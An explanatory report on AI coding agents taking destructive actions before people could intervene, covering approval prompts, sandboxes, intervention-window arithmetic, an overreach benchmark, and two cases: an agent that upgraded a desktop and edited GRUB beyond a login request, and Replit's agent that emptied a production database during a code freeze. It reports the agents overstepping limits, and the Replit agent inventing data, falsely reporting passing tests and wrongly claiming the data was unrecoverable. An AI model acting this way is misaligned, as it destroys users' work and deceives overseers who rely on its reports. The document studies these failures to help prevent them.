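# AI agent incidents in which destructive actions finished before anyone could intervene

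## How an agent's command takes effect and when a person can stop it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Programmers use agents to repair code, run tests, manage databases and set up rented servers. The commands act on real computers, usually with the same permissions as the person using the agent. Since 2024, users have reported agents that deleted databases, home directories (the folders that hold a person's own files), whole drives and cloud infrastructure before anyone stopped them. Some of those losses turned out to be recoverable, and some of the deletions were slow enough for a person to have interrupted them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a command gets from the model to the machine, where a person can halt it, and how long they have to do so.

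### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes how software turns that text into actions. When the user gives a task, the software sends the model the task, the conversation so far, and a list of tools. Tools are operations the software can perform, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes). The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software checks each request against its permission settings. If they allow the request, the software runs it and sends the output back to the model, which replies again. This cycle repeats until the model sends a reply that contains no tool request.

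In an example from Anthropic, a user types one sentence asking an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. On harder tasks, the agent can chain dozens of tool calls this way, and the cycle has no maximum length unless the developer sets one. A limit of two rounds would have stopped the agent in this example just before the edit.

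The cycle also continues after a person refuses a command. The software sends the model a rejection message in place of the command's output, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A person who refuses one delete command may therefore see a differently worded one a few seconds later.

### Approval prompts, auto-run and sandboxes

The permission check is the point in the loop where a person can stop a command before it has done anything. In the strictest setting, the tool shows an approval prompt with the proposed command and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls this setting Manual. It requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

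Auto-run is any setting under which some or all commands skip the prompt. An allowlist approves particular commands in advance, such as the one that runs a project's tests, while a deny rule blocks particular commands regardless of the user's other settings. Claude Code's "accept edits" setting skips the prompt for file edits and a few common file commands inside the working folder, including `rm`, the Unix command for deleting. A bypass setting runs nearly everything immediately, and Anthropic tells users to use it only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

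Older versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode by default. In late 2026, an ordinary session starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews most commands and blocks those it classifies as risky. On a default installation, software now does much of the reviewing that a person used to do, though the cases from 2024 and 2025 predate this change.

An approval setting determines whether a command runs, while a sandbox limits what a running command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes both for Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, the operating system lets Codex write only in the project folder and blocks network access, and Codex prompts the user when a command needs more than that. OpenAI offers three common approval policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when a command needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. The sandbox stays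 on even when the user chooses "never". A separate full-access option, which OpenAI nicknames "yolo" and does not recommend, removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

When a sandbox blocks network access, an agent's command cannot send a deletion request to a cloud provider, however the command is worded. But the sandbox does not protect what is inside it from deletion. Anthropic notes that a sandboxed command can still delete the working folder.

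Several of these controls also depend on recognising a dangerous command from its text. Claude Code checks for the deletion of critical locations such as the home directory or the root of the disk, but it examines only `rm` and `rmdir`, although other programs can delete the same folders. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands. The text also may not reveal the target. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes the contents of whichever folder the variable DIR names, and if DIR is empty, it starts from the root of the disk. Neither the software nor a person reading that line in an approval prompt can tell from the text alone which folder's contents it will delete.

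An instruction in the conversation, such as "do not touch the live database", reaches the model as text, not as a permission setting. Claude Code's auto mode treats such an instruction as a reason to block a command that would violate it, but the tool condenses long conversations, and the condensed version may omit the instruction. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

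### The intervention window

Once a command is running, whether a person can stop it becomes a question of arithmetic. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the loss. The intervention window, W, is the time between the moment a person could first see the action and that point:

**W = (point of no return) − (first moment visible)**

Against it stands the person's response time, R:

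**R = notice + understand + decide + act**

A veto during execution, meaning a stop that takes effect before the point of no return, is possible only if W is greater than R. Guidance from the University of York on human control of autonomous systems gives a broader condition, that people can override a system only where they have "the time, knowledge and skills to do so". Knowledge and skill affect the formula's middle terms. For example, someone who cannot read shell commands may take minutes to complete "understand", or never complete it.

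In a hypothetical case under auto-run, a command appears on the screen at 10:00:00 and starts at once. It takes a few seconds to connect to a database server, which carries out the deletion at 10:00:06. The time available to stop the command (W) is therefore 6 seconds. The user is watching and reacts quickly, taking 2 seconds to notice the line, 5 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to press the stop key. This response time (R) is 10 seconds, so the stop arrives 4 seconds after the deletion.

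If the user is away and returns twenty minutes after the command appears, noticing it alone takes 1,200 seconds, and R rises to 1,208. Even a deletion a hundred times slower, with a window of ten minutes, would have finished before the user returned.

An approval prompt makes the command wait for the user's answer. The point of no return then comes 6 seconds after the user accepts, and if the user refuses, the command does not run.

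| Situation | W | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-run, user watching | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | Stop arrives 4 seconds late |
| Auto-run, user away for 20 minutes | 6 seconds | 1,208 seconds | Stop arrives about 20 minutes late |
| Approval prompt, user watching | Open until the user accepts | 10 seconds | User can refuse in time |
| Approval prompt, user away for 20 minutes | Open until the user accepts | 1,208 seconds | User can refuse in time; the agent sits idle |

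The idle agent in the last row partly explains why people turn approval prompts off. A prompt also only gives the user time. A user who accepts out of habit doesn't use that time, and if they then realise the mistake, they have the same 6 seconds to stop the command as they would have had without a prompt.

The calculation treats the loss as a single event, which suits a database deleted in one operation. Many deletions work through a list, so each file has its own point of no return. If a command deletes 600 files at 20 a second, it takes 30 seconds, and a user who responds in 10 seconds loses 200 files and keeps 400. The number of files lost is the deletion speed multiplied by the response time, R, up to the total. A late stop can still save some files, although the user doesn't control which ones are deleted first.

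Whether a user can stop the agent in time depends partly on how they try. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes pressing Escape, which cancels the running tool call, from typing a message and pressing Enter. The typed message joins a queue, and the model receives it only when the calls already running have finished. If the user types "stop" during one long deletion, the "act" term lasts as long as the deletion does, so R can never be smaller than W. If the agent is instead issuing many short commands, the message reaches the model between two of them and may save whatever has not yet been deleted.

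Pressing Escape stops an operation only on the user's side. If a cloud provider has already accepted a deletion request from the command, the deletion generally continues on the provider's machines.

### The level at which silence means consent

Engineers were thinking about this arrangement well before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels running from full human control to full computer autonomy. At the sixth level, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", as reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

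The level assumes that the computer announces the action before starting it, that the person is present to receive the announcement, that the stop works and, above all, that the delay, W, exceeds R. A designer who builds such a system chooses W deliberately and can allow for a slow or distracted operator.

An agent on auto-run resembles this level because the command appears on the screen and the user can press a key to stop it. But nobody has set how long the user has to do so, and the window lasts only as long as the command takes to run. Auto-run fits the seventh level better, where the computer executes automatically and then informs the person. The stop key works throughout, but this doesn't change the classification because a fast command finishes before the user can press it.

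With an approval prompt, by contrast, the command does not run if nobody answers. Claude Code now has a timed version of this prompt for the deletion of critical locations. In its two most permissive settings, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If the countdown expires, Claude Code refuses the command and lets the agent carry on with something else. Pressing any key stops the countdown and keeps the prompt open. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this sort immediately, until the user sends a new message. This reverses the sixth level, so a deletion does not go ahead because the user is away, at least if the check recognises it.

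Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that supervising a running system achieves much. A person "on the loop" watches and may step in, but doesn't approve each action. Leins argues that this position "will almost certainly not" let anyone pause, reflect, question and stop the machine as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be false. That seems right for a six-second deletion, but it goes too far as a general claim about agents, because some destructive commands run for minutes and a user at the screen can stop them before they finish.

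Another criticism comes from *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it places automation and human control at opposite ends of a single line, as though more of one had to mean less of the other. It proposes putting them on separate axes and aiming for high levels of both. Delayed deletion is an example of how that might be possible. The service only marks data as deleted and keeps it for a set time, so an agent can delete without asking anybody and a person can reverse the deletion days later.

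### Recovery and the meaning of "irreversible"

A person has three chances to prevent a lasting loss: refusing the command beforehand, stopping it midway, and recovering the data afterwards. Refusal fails when no approval prompt appears or the person misjudges it. Stopping the command usually fails because there is too little time. Recovery depends on which copies existed before the command ran, where they were, and whether the same command could reach them.

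*Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on what happens after an agent goes wrong, explains that whether an action can be undone often depends on earlier preparation. Permanently deleting a file from a local disk is final if there is no backup. An instruction to delete a cloud server that holds customer data may be final if there is no snapshot, which is a saved copy of the system's state that its owner can restore. Some actions can never be undone, and Vanlightly's example is an email that the wrong person has already read. Most of the rest can be undone only if someone has set up a means of recovery, such as read-only backups, storage that keeps earlier versions, or a journal that records each operation before it happens.

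Whether a command is irreversible therefore depends partly on the system it runs on. A delete command that destroys a year's work on one computer may set the user back only an afternoon on another that made a backup overnight. On a rented service, the provider's choices matter as much as the customer's. The provider may erase deleted data at once or hold it for some days, and it may keep copies that the customer cannot see or restore without help from its staff. This means a user can honestly report a loss as permanent and turn out to be wrong.

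Agents' own undo functions can reverse only some of their actions. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, and the user can return to the earlier state by pressing Escape twice. Anthropic states that these copies cover only file changes and cannot restore databases, deployments or other remote systems. For a production database, which holds a live service's real data, the user has to rely on permission settings to prevent damage and on someone's backups to recover from it.

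### The quality of the evidence

Most public information about these incidents comes from the people affected, in social media posts, forum threads and bug reports, often with screenshots of the conversation. A screenshot can show which command ran and the order of events, but it seldom shows how many seconds passed between two lines, which is needed to determine W and R. Many reconstructions can therefore give only a rough duration, or a bound inferred from the type of command.

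Better records often exist. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's computer, and Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions and tool results, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Few of the people who lost data have published these records. Some may be unable to, because Claude Code stores its session records in the home directory by default, and a command that erases that directory erases them too.

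The reports are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to post about losing a database than about pressing Escape in time. They can show how human intervention fails, but not how often it succeeds.

The agent's own explanation needs the most caution. After a deletion, users commonly ask the agent why it did it, and the reply can read like a confession, with motives and remorse. The model generates that reply, like any other, from the text of the conversation. That text includes the commands and their output, so the reply may describe correctly what ran, but it doesn't include the computation that led the model to write the command. A statement such as "I panicked" is a plausible continuation of the conversation, shaped in part by how the user phrased the question, not a record of the model's reasons.

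Such replies can also be wrong about the outside world. In the best-known case, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 and told the user that a rollback would be impossible. Vanlightly recounts that the user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

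## An agent that upgraded a desktop computer until it would not start (2024)

In autumn 2024 Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to connect to his desktop computer from his laptop but did not know the desktop's address on the local network. He asked his own agent to do it, using a small program that let Anthropic's model Claude run shell commands and see their output. The agent found the desktop and logged in, which was all he had asked for. It then upgraded the desktop's software and edited its start-up settings, and the computer would no longer start.

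The agent worked slowly. Shlegeris was away for ten minutes of the run, and the agent was still working when he returned to his laptop and read what it had done.

### The request and the ten minutes that followed

Shlegeris described the run in a short post, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *AI #84*. Shlegeris had asked the agent whether it could "ssh with the username buck to the computer on my network" that accepted SSH connections. SSH is a standard way to log in to one computer from another and run commands there. He then walked away and forgot that the agent was running.

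When he returned, the agent had found the desktop and logged in. It had looked through information about the system and started upgrading several programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent investigated why `apt`, the program that installs software on many Linux systems, was taking so long. The upgrade eventually succeeded, but the machine did not have the new kernel, and the agent edited the configuration of GRUB, the program that starts Linux when the computer is switched on.

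Shlegeris writes that the agent "got impatient" with `apt` and "decided to continue" after logging in, but he could observe only a series of commands. The post gives their order and one duration, the ten minutes he was away.

Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode* reports that Shlegeris had asked for routine duties that included updating some software, and that the agent went on to install other updates he had not intended. Shlegeris's post, which the same article quotes, mentions no such duties. By his account, the agent had already finished its task when it began the first update, whereas in Neowin's version updating software was part of the task and the agent did more of it than he intended.

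Shlegeris had asked the agent to find a computer, but the account it logged in to also let it reconfigure the machine. Installing a kernel and editing GRUB's settings normally require administrator rights, so the account must have had those rights or been able to obtain them without Shlegeris at the keyboard.

### Why the fault appeared only at the next restart

The kernel controls the processor, memory and disks, and every other program depends on it. A Linux upgrade normally saves the new kernel to disk alongside the old one. The running kernel stays in memory until the computer shuts down, so a machine can keep using the old version for weeks after an upgrade.

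This may be why the agent edited GRUB. If it checked which kernel the desktop was running, it would have seen the old version even after a successful upgrade, which a restart normally fixes. But the installation could also have gone wrong in some way that the agent detected.

GRUB is a boot loader, a small program that runs before the operating system. Its configuration specifies which kernel file to load and which part of the disk holds the rest of the system. GRUB loads that kernel, hands control to it and does not run again until the next start. The computer will not finish starting if the configuration specifies a missing file or the wrong part of the disk, or if the new kernel lacks a driver it needs to read the disk.

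A computer does not use an edited GRUB configuration or a newly installed kernel until it restarts. After the edit, a person at the desktop could still have opened files and browsed the web, and an agent checking its work with further commands would have found nothing wrong. Neowin attributes the failure to the damage to GRUB. That is plausible, but a faulty kernel installation would have produced the same visible failure, and Shlegeris reports only the order of events.

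### Where a person could have stopped it

The computer did not fail until the restart, so every change before then could still be corrected from a working command line. Destructive mistakes usually can't be corrected that late. When an agent deletes a database, for example, the data is gone once the server has carried out the command.

| Step | State of the desktop | What a stop at this point would have achieved |
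|---|---|---|
| Agent finds the desktop and logs in | Unchanged | Task done, nothing to repair |
| Agent reads system information | Unchanged | Nothing to repair |
| Agent starts the upgrade | Downloading, then installing | No harm during the download; possibly half-installed programs afterwards, usually repairable |
| Agent investigates the slow upgrade | Upgrade unfinished | The same |
| Upgrade finishes | Old kernel still running | Time to check the new kernel before any restart |
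| Agent edits GRUB's settings | Running normally | Old settings can go back |
| Shlegeris returns after ten minutes and lets the agent continue | Running normally | Old settings can go back |
| Computer restarts | Does not start | Too late to prevent the failure |

The best time to stop the agent was at the first opportunity, when it had the desktop's address but had not changed anything on that computer. Shlegeris needed only the address. The installation was the one awkward time to interrupt, because stopping the program on the laptop does not always stop a command already running on the desktop, and a half-finished installation can itself cause trouble. Anyone who intervened then would have done better to let `apt` finish before stopping the agent.

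Speed explains very little of this incident, because a user at the screen would have had most of ten minutes to act and might have needed only ten seconds. Shlegeris's absence explains why nobody objected to the upgrade, but not why the run continued until the computer failed. The run was so slow that he returned before the failure, even though he had forgotten about it. He read that the agent had edited his GRUB configuration and could still have stopped it, but he was "amused enough to just let it continue".

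Neither Shlegeris nor Neowin says who restarted the machine. Either way, Shlegeris could have prevented the restart, by stopping the agent first or by not restarting the machine himself.

Even a more attentive user might not have objected to the upgrade, because installing updates is ordinary maintenance and could pass at a glance for part of the job. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, includes actions that are deceptive in this way. Its participants oversaw an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's stated goals and 7 went beyond them. In one of the seven, the agent phoned an airport although the task had not called for it. Because such an action can look helpful, the supervisor has to compare it with the original request as well as ask whether it seems harmful.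 That comparison would have been easy for Shlegeris, because his request was one line long and did not call for a kernel upgrade.

### What was lost, and what Shlegeris made of it

Shlegeris's post ends with a computer that does not start, and it mentions neither lost files nor a repair. This kind of failure usually leaves the files on the disk intact. The owner can often select the older kernel from GRUB's menu, if the menu still appears. Otherwise, the owner can start Linux from a USB stick and correct the settings on the internal disk, or at least copy the files off it. That takes some skill and, for a desktop, physical access to the machine. The damage was probably fixable in an evening.

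He blamed himself, writing that this was probably "the most annoying thing" that had happened to him through being "wildly reckless" with an agent. thezvi agreed that he had been "very much asking for it" and had in effect chosen to let it happen, but added that such agents proactively meddle like this by default when pursuing a goal, and that they were still quite bad at it.

Shlegeris's recklessness explains why the agent was unsupervised, but not why it upgraded the computer. Nobody had asked for an upgrade, and a careful user would not have expected a request to log in to lead to one.

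### Agents that carry on after the task is done

The request was narrow, except that it did not tell the agent when to stop. The agent loop did not set a stopping point either, since it runs until the model stops requesting commands. Claude could have ended the run after the login by reporting the desktop's address, but it requested another command, and the program ran it.

A benchmark published two years later measures how often coding agents exceed their instructions. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an overeager action by two conditions. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, openly or by implication. An operation *op* is overeager if

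**op is not in A, and op either changes something or reads something sensitive.**

Sensitive material is anything on a list drawn up beforehand, which includes login keys and command history. Under this definition, the desktop login does not count because Shlegeris requested it. Looking through the system information probably does not count either, since it changed nothing and may not have touched anything sensitive. The upgrade is the first step that clearly meets both conditions, and the GRUB edit is the second. The definition applies whether or not an action succeeds, so a flawless upgrade would also have counted.

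In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth has a name that makes it look out of date but is the only copy of the passwords for a live service. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Qu and colleagues tested four products, and three deleted the passwords. The desktop case is similar, except that Shlegeris's agent had already finished its task when it went too far.

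Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. For a fourth product, OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. These figures give only a little support to thezvi's word "default", because overreach was common in the first three products but still limited to a minority of runs. Everyday rates could be lower, since every scenario contained a deliberate temptation.

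The software around the model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The products differ in many ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of asking before acting. It does show that an agent's restraint depends on more than the model, so the home-made wrapper could plausibly have been part of the cause.

The prompt's wording also affected how often Claude Code overreached. It overreached in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt included a block spelling out what the user had consented to, and in 17.1% when that block was removed and everything else stayed the same. Qu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the obvious test design, which states the user's consent in the prompt, because an agent that has the boundary in writing no longer needs to infer it. The result also suggests that users can reduce overreach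 by stating limits explicitly. An instruction to report the address and then stop might well have kept the desktop working, although the benchmark did not test that exact instruction.

### How far the home-made agent resembles commercial ones

Shlegeris's program evidently ran without approval prompts, since it continued for ten minutes with nobody there to answer them. It was like a commercial agent on auto-run in that respect and in its central loop. It lacked the safeguards that companies have built around that loop, such as prompts, sandboxes and, more recently, a second model that reviews commands.

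A tool that asked for approval before each shell command would have stopped at or before the login and waited for Shlegeris to return. Codex's default sandbox, which blocks network access, would have required approval before the agent could connect to the desktop. But once a user approves the connection, a sandbox on the laptop doesn't restrict the commands that run on the desktop. A user who allowlists SSH in general may have approved the kernel upgrade along with the login.

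Some commercial products also give their models standing instructions that discourage stopping to ask. An agent prompt in *Leaked Prompts*, published on the website of the code editor Zed, tells the model to keep going until the task is "completely resolved" and to ask only when it cannot get information from the project or when going ahead would be risky. This guards against an agent giving up too early, but Shlegeris's agent kept going when it should have stopped.

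In *Proceed Without Asking*, a Claude Code user who writes as elliotmilco describes finding a passage in that product which tells the model that nobody is following the work live or available for questions, and that it should take reversible steps without asking if they serve the request. The user was in fact watching, with the tool in its manual setting. The passage seems to reach only some users. Elliotmilco found that the software inserts it under certain configurations, and the agent on a work account denied having it, though that denial is weak evidence. The text itself was in the program's files.

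The passage discourages the model from pausing to ask in conversation, except about destructive actions and "genuine scope changes". It leaves approval prompts in place, which the software enforces separately. As written, the exception covers Shlegeris's desktop, because upgrading a computer is a different job from finding it. But the model has to recognise that the job has changed, and in 2024 Claude went from finding the computer to upgrading it without asking. An edit to a settings file also looks reversible, but this one was reversible only until the computer restarted.

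## An agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze (Replit, July 2025)

Unlike Shlegeris, Jason Lemkin repeatedly told his agent what to leave alone, often in capital letters, but it changed his project anyway. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build business software. In July 2025 he was making an app on Replit, a website where users describe the program they want and an agent writes and runs it, which users call "vibe coding". On 17 or 18 July, during a code freeze he had declared, Lemkin found the app's database of business contacts empty. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but one had done so by 19 July.

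Almost everything public about the deletion comes from Lemkin's posts and from screenshots of the agent answering his questions afterwards. These do not establish which command emptied the database, when it ran, or whether Lemkin was at his computer.

### From the first prototype to the second broken freeze

Lemkin's first article about Replit, which SaaStr published on 12 July, is enthusiastic. He had built a rough copy of another company's product for fun, then started a second project that he hoped people would pay for. After two and a half days and $200, he judged it 5% to 10% finished. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) reports that by 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his monthly plan and was "not even mad about it".

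The agent was already damaging his work by then. In *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil traces the trouble to day four, when the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own and adding invented people to the database. Day four was 13 July by the count in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

| Date (2025) | Event |
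|---|---|
| About 10 July | Lemkin starts using Replit |
| 12 July | He describes his first prototype and a second, more serious project |
| 13 July | The agent is overwriting parts of the app and adding invented records |
| 17 July | He complains that the agent has covered up bugs with fake data and false test reports |
| Before the loss, exact date unknown | He declares a code freeze |
| 17 or 18 July | He finds the database empty, and the agent states that a rollback is impossible |
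| 19 July | He reports that the rollback worked, and goes back to building |
| 20 July | He asks for another freeze, and the agent breaks it |

The sources disagree about the day of the loss. Gil puts it on day eight, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts its discovery on day nine. By TechTarget's count, those days were 17 and 18 July, but a post by Lemkin from 17 July, quoted by The Register, begins "Day 7". Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* places his posts about the deletion on Thursday evening, 17 July, while Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, dates them to 18 July. Time zones may explain the different dates for the posts, because Thursday evening in California, where Lemkin's fund has its office, is already Friday in Europe.

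Two public catalogues of AI failures also differ on the date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives 18 July, and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives 19 July. All of these dates are when somebody noticed or reported the loss. None of the sources gives a time for the deletion.

### Which command emptied the database

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes the screenshots, in which the agent names the command as `npm run db:push`. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the same line. `npm run` starts a shortcut defined in the project's files. In a project that uses Drizzle, a library for managing database tables, `db:push` normally compares the tables described in the code with those in the database, then changes the database to match the code. If the code no longer mentions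 a table, this can mean deleting the table and all its rows. If the code and database already match, Drizzle prints "No changes detected" and leaves the database unchanged.

The agent's explanation is hard to reconcile with this. It wrote that it ran the command because "the database appeared empty", and that it thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported no changes. Taken literally, this means the data was gone before the command ran, so the command had nothing to delete. Yet the agent also wrote that it had "destroyed all production data". Perhaps its first query was misleading and the records were still there until the command ran, or perhaps an earlier command had removed them and this one was a failed attempt at repair.

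Lemkin's first reaction fits the second possibility. He wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". The agent also wrote that the system had worked when he last logged in and that something had since cleared the data. Fast Company, as excerpted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, also reported that he ordered the freeze and later returned to the project to find the records erased. The command the press quoted may therefore not be the one that deleted the data.

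In one line of 80 Level's transcript, however, the agent says that Lemkin "immediately" told it to stop, "But it was already too late", which suggests he was at the screen. Both accounts can be true if the data vanished while he was away and the agent ran the push in front of him after he came back. That reading fits most of the evidence, but confirming it would require a log.

Lemkin seems to have learned of the loss indirectly. "I caught it when our batch processing failed", he wrote, referring to a job that works through many records at once. He then pressed the agent to explain. His "it" could mean the deletion or the false test results he mentions just before. In either case, the agent had been reporting that tests passed when they had not. Such reports give a user little reason to check the database, which lengthens the "notice" part of the response time.

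The claim that the deletion took seconds comes only from the agent, which Fortune quotes as writing, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week, so "months" is wrong. The speed is plausible because a database server can delete a few thousand rows in well under one second, but neither Lemkin's posts nor the press reports include a timed log. The speed would have made no difference if Lemkin was away. The Stack points out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events.

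### Why the freeze did not bind the agent

The freeze consisted of written instructions, some in a project file and some in the conversation. The file, `replit.md`, included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* quotes another rule from the file, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin repeated such instructions in the conversation. He later wrote on SaaStr that he had warned the agent eleven times in capitals not to change the code, but in the video that The Register quotes, the eleven warnings seem to be about inventing fake data.

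Qu and colleagues found that written limits can make a model overreach less often. But the database server never receives those limits. It checks the login details sent with a command, and the agent's login allowed it to write and delete. According to heise online, Replit at the time used a single database for preview, testing and the live app. The agent needed to change tables to build the app, so it could also change the tables that held the live records.

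This arrangement left Lemkin without an easy fix. Making the whole database read-only would have stopped the agent from deleting anything, but it would also have stopped the app from saving new contacts. An enforced freeze would have needed two logins, one that let the app add and change records and another that let the agent only read them. If the agent had then tried to delete the contacts table, the server would have returned a permission error, however the agent worded the command. The agent would also have needed to have no access to the app's login, which it could otherwise have used instead of its own.

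The code needs a separate lock, which software teams usually set in the system that stores the official version of their code. That system can reject changes until a named person lifts the freeze, while an agent could still edit its own copy without affecting the live app. This would not have protected Lemkin's contacts, because deleting rows from a database doesn't change any code. He had asked for a "code and action freeze", and freezing actions required limiting the agent's access to the database.

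In TechTarget, Forrester Research analyst Andrew Cornwall argues that developers should never rely "on AI guardrails alone" and should apply the controls that professional teams already use. Lemkin came to think that Replit's design did not allow such controls. On 20 July he posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps of this kind. Seconds after the post, in their first exchange of the day, the agent violated the freeze again. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of code, without deleting a database.

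### The chances to prevent the loss

Lemkin's longest opportunity to protect the data came before the deletion. The agent was adding invented records to the database by about 13 July, which gave him up to four days to copy the real contacts somewhere the agent could not reach. The invented records were reason enough to make a copy, because mixing fictional people with real ones can ruin a contact list even if nothing is deleted.

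Lemkin had no opportunity to intervene when the agent issued the command. His rule about permission relied on the model to ask him, with no approval prompt to enforce it. The model requested the command without asking, and the software ran it immediately.

Once the command was running, there was probably less than a second in which to stop it. If Lemkin was at the screen and typed "Stop", as the agent's text suggests, he did so after the command had finished. The broken freeze of 20 July supports this, since he was using the tool when the agent made the change and still learned of it only afterwards.

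Recovery was the only option left. Replit had kept earlier versions of the project, including its database, and the agent's command had not affected them. The user almost did not use these versions because of what the agent told him.

### The false claim that nobody could restore the data

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had "destroyed all database versions". According to heise online, it also told him that no automatic backups existed. All of this was false. Lemkin believed it at first, and posted that he could not roll back and would never trust Replit again. On 19 July he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune and Gil report that he recovered the data himself, while Fast Company credits Replit.

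The false information was a second failure, separate from the deletion, because it affected what the user did next. A rollback on Replit discards everything done after the chosen save point, so the longer a user spends rebuilding the app by hand, the more work a rollback would erase. A user who believes the data is gone may also delete the project and start again, or wait until the provider's copies expire. Either can make a recoverable loss permanent without another command from the agent. In Lemkin's case the damage was limited to delay, as the AI Incident Database records, though he wrote in his own article that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

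The agent had no reliable basis for its answer about a rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The model produced a plausible statement about databases in general, much as it produced "panicked" when Lemkin asked for its reasons. Replit's public quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found out that it was wrong.

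The claim also spread beyond the conversation. Analytics India Magazine reported that "there was no way to reverse the operation", and the OECD's entry lists permanent data loss. A count of irreversible agent accidents based on such records will include this one, although Lemkin had his data back by 19 July.

### The size of the loss and the case against Lemkin

The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies. These figures appear in the agent's own list of what it had destroyed, a weak source, but Lemkin repeated them in his article after the recovery. According to heise online, he described the app as a demo that contained real data. heise online also reports that around 100 hours of work were lost. By Lemkin's account, though, he had spent roughly that long on the app before the deletion, and the rollback should have restored much of that work. Runtime concludes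 that the incident harmed no actual user data.

Several critics thought Lemkin was largely at fault. The Stack called "production" a grand term for a quickly made pet project and asked whether he was gullible or "trolling for engagement". It also faulted him for not reading the documentation. A Tom's Hardware commenter wrote that nobody with any experience sends changes straight to production, whether or not an AI is involved.

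Lemkin partly accepts this. In his SaaStr article, he asks "Our fault?" and answers that he never thought Replit would use the same database for preview and development. Runtime partly supports him, noting that he is an investor, not a professional developer, and that Replit sells its product as a way for anyone to build real apps. The Register found the company advertising itself as "The safest place for vibe coding".

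The critics are right that Lemkin should have kept a copy of the data. Exporting about 2,400 records takes little time or skill, and by 17 July he had seen the agent invent data and misreport tests. Their criticism that he didn't separate development from production data is weaker, because Replit did not yet offer a second database. A more experienced developer might have noticed this and kept the contacts elsewhere, but Replit was selling to people without that experience.

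### How Replit keeps the two databases apart

Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Sources date his statement to 19, 20 or 21 July. He offered Lemkin a refund, promised a postmortem, and announced that Replit had started giving each app separate development and production databases. He also promised staging environments (copies of an app for testing changes before release), gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation, and said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Lemkin replied "Mega improvements - love it!" and was using Replit again by 22 July, partly because he expected no better from its competitors.

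Replit released the separate databases in beta on 21 July. In its announcement, which PulseAugur reproduces in part, it acknowledged that a single database had made it "challenging to safely test and deploy updates". But the shared database had also simplified changes, Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, because nobody had to carry them from one database to another. Separating the databases meant that Replit had to build that step.

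As of 2026, the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the production database, according to Replit's documentation. Programs on Replit find their database through a setting named `DATABASE_URL`, which now holds different addresses in the agent's workspace and in the published app. If the agent ran `npm run db:push` today, the command would normally reach the development database and leave the live records unchanged. The agent views live data through a read replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no changes.

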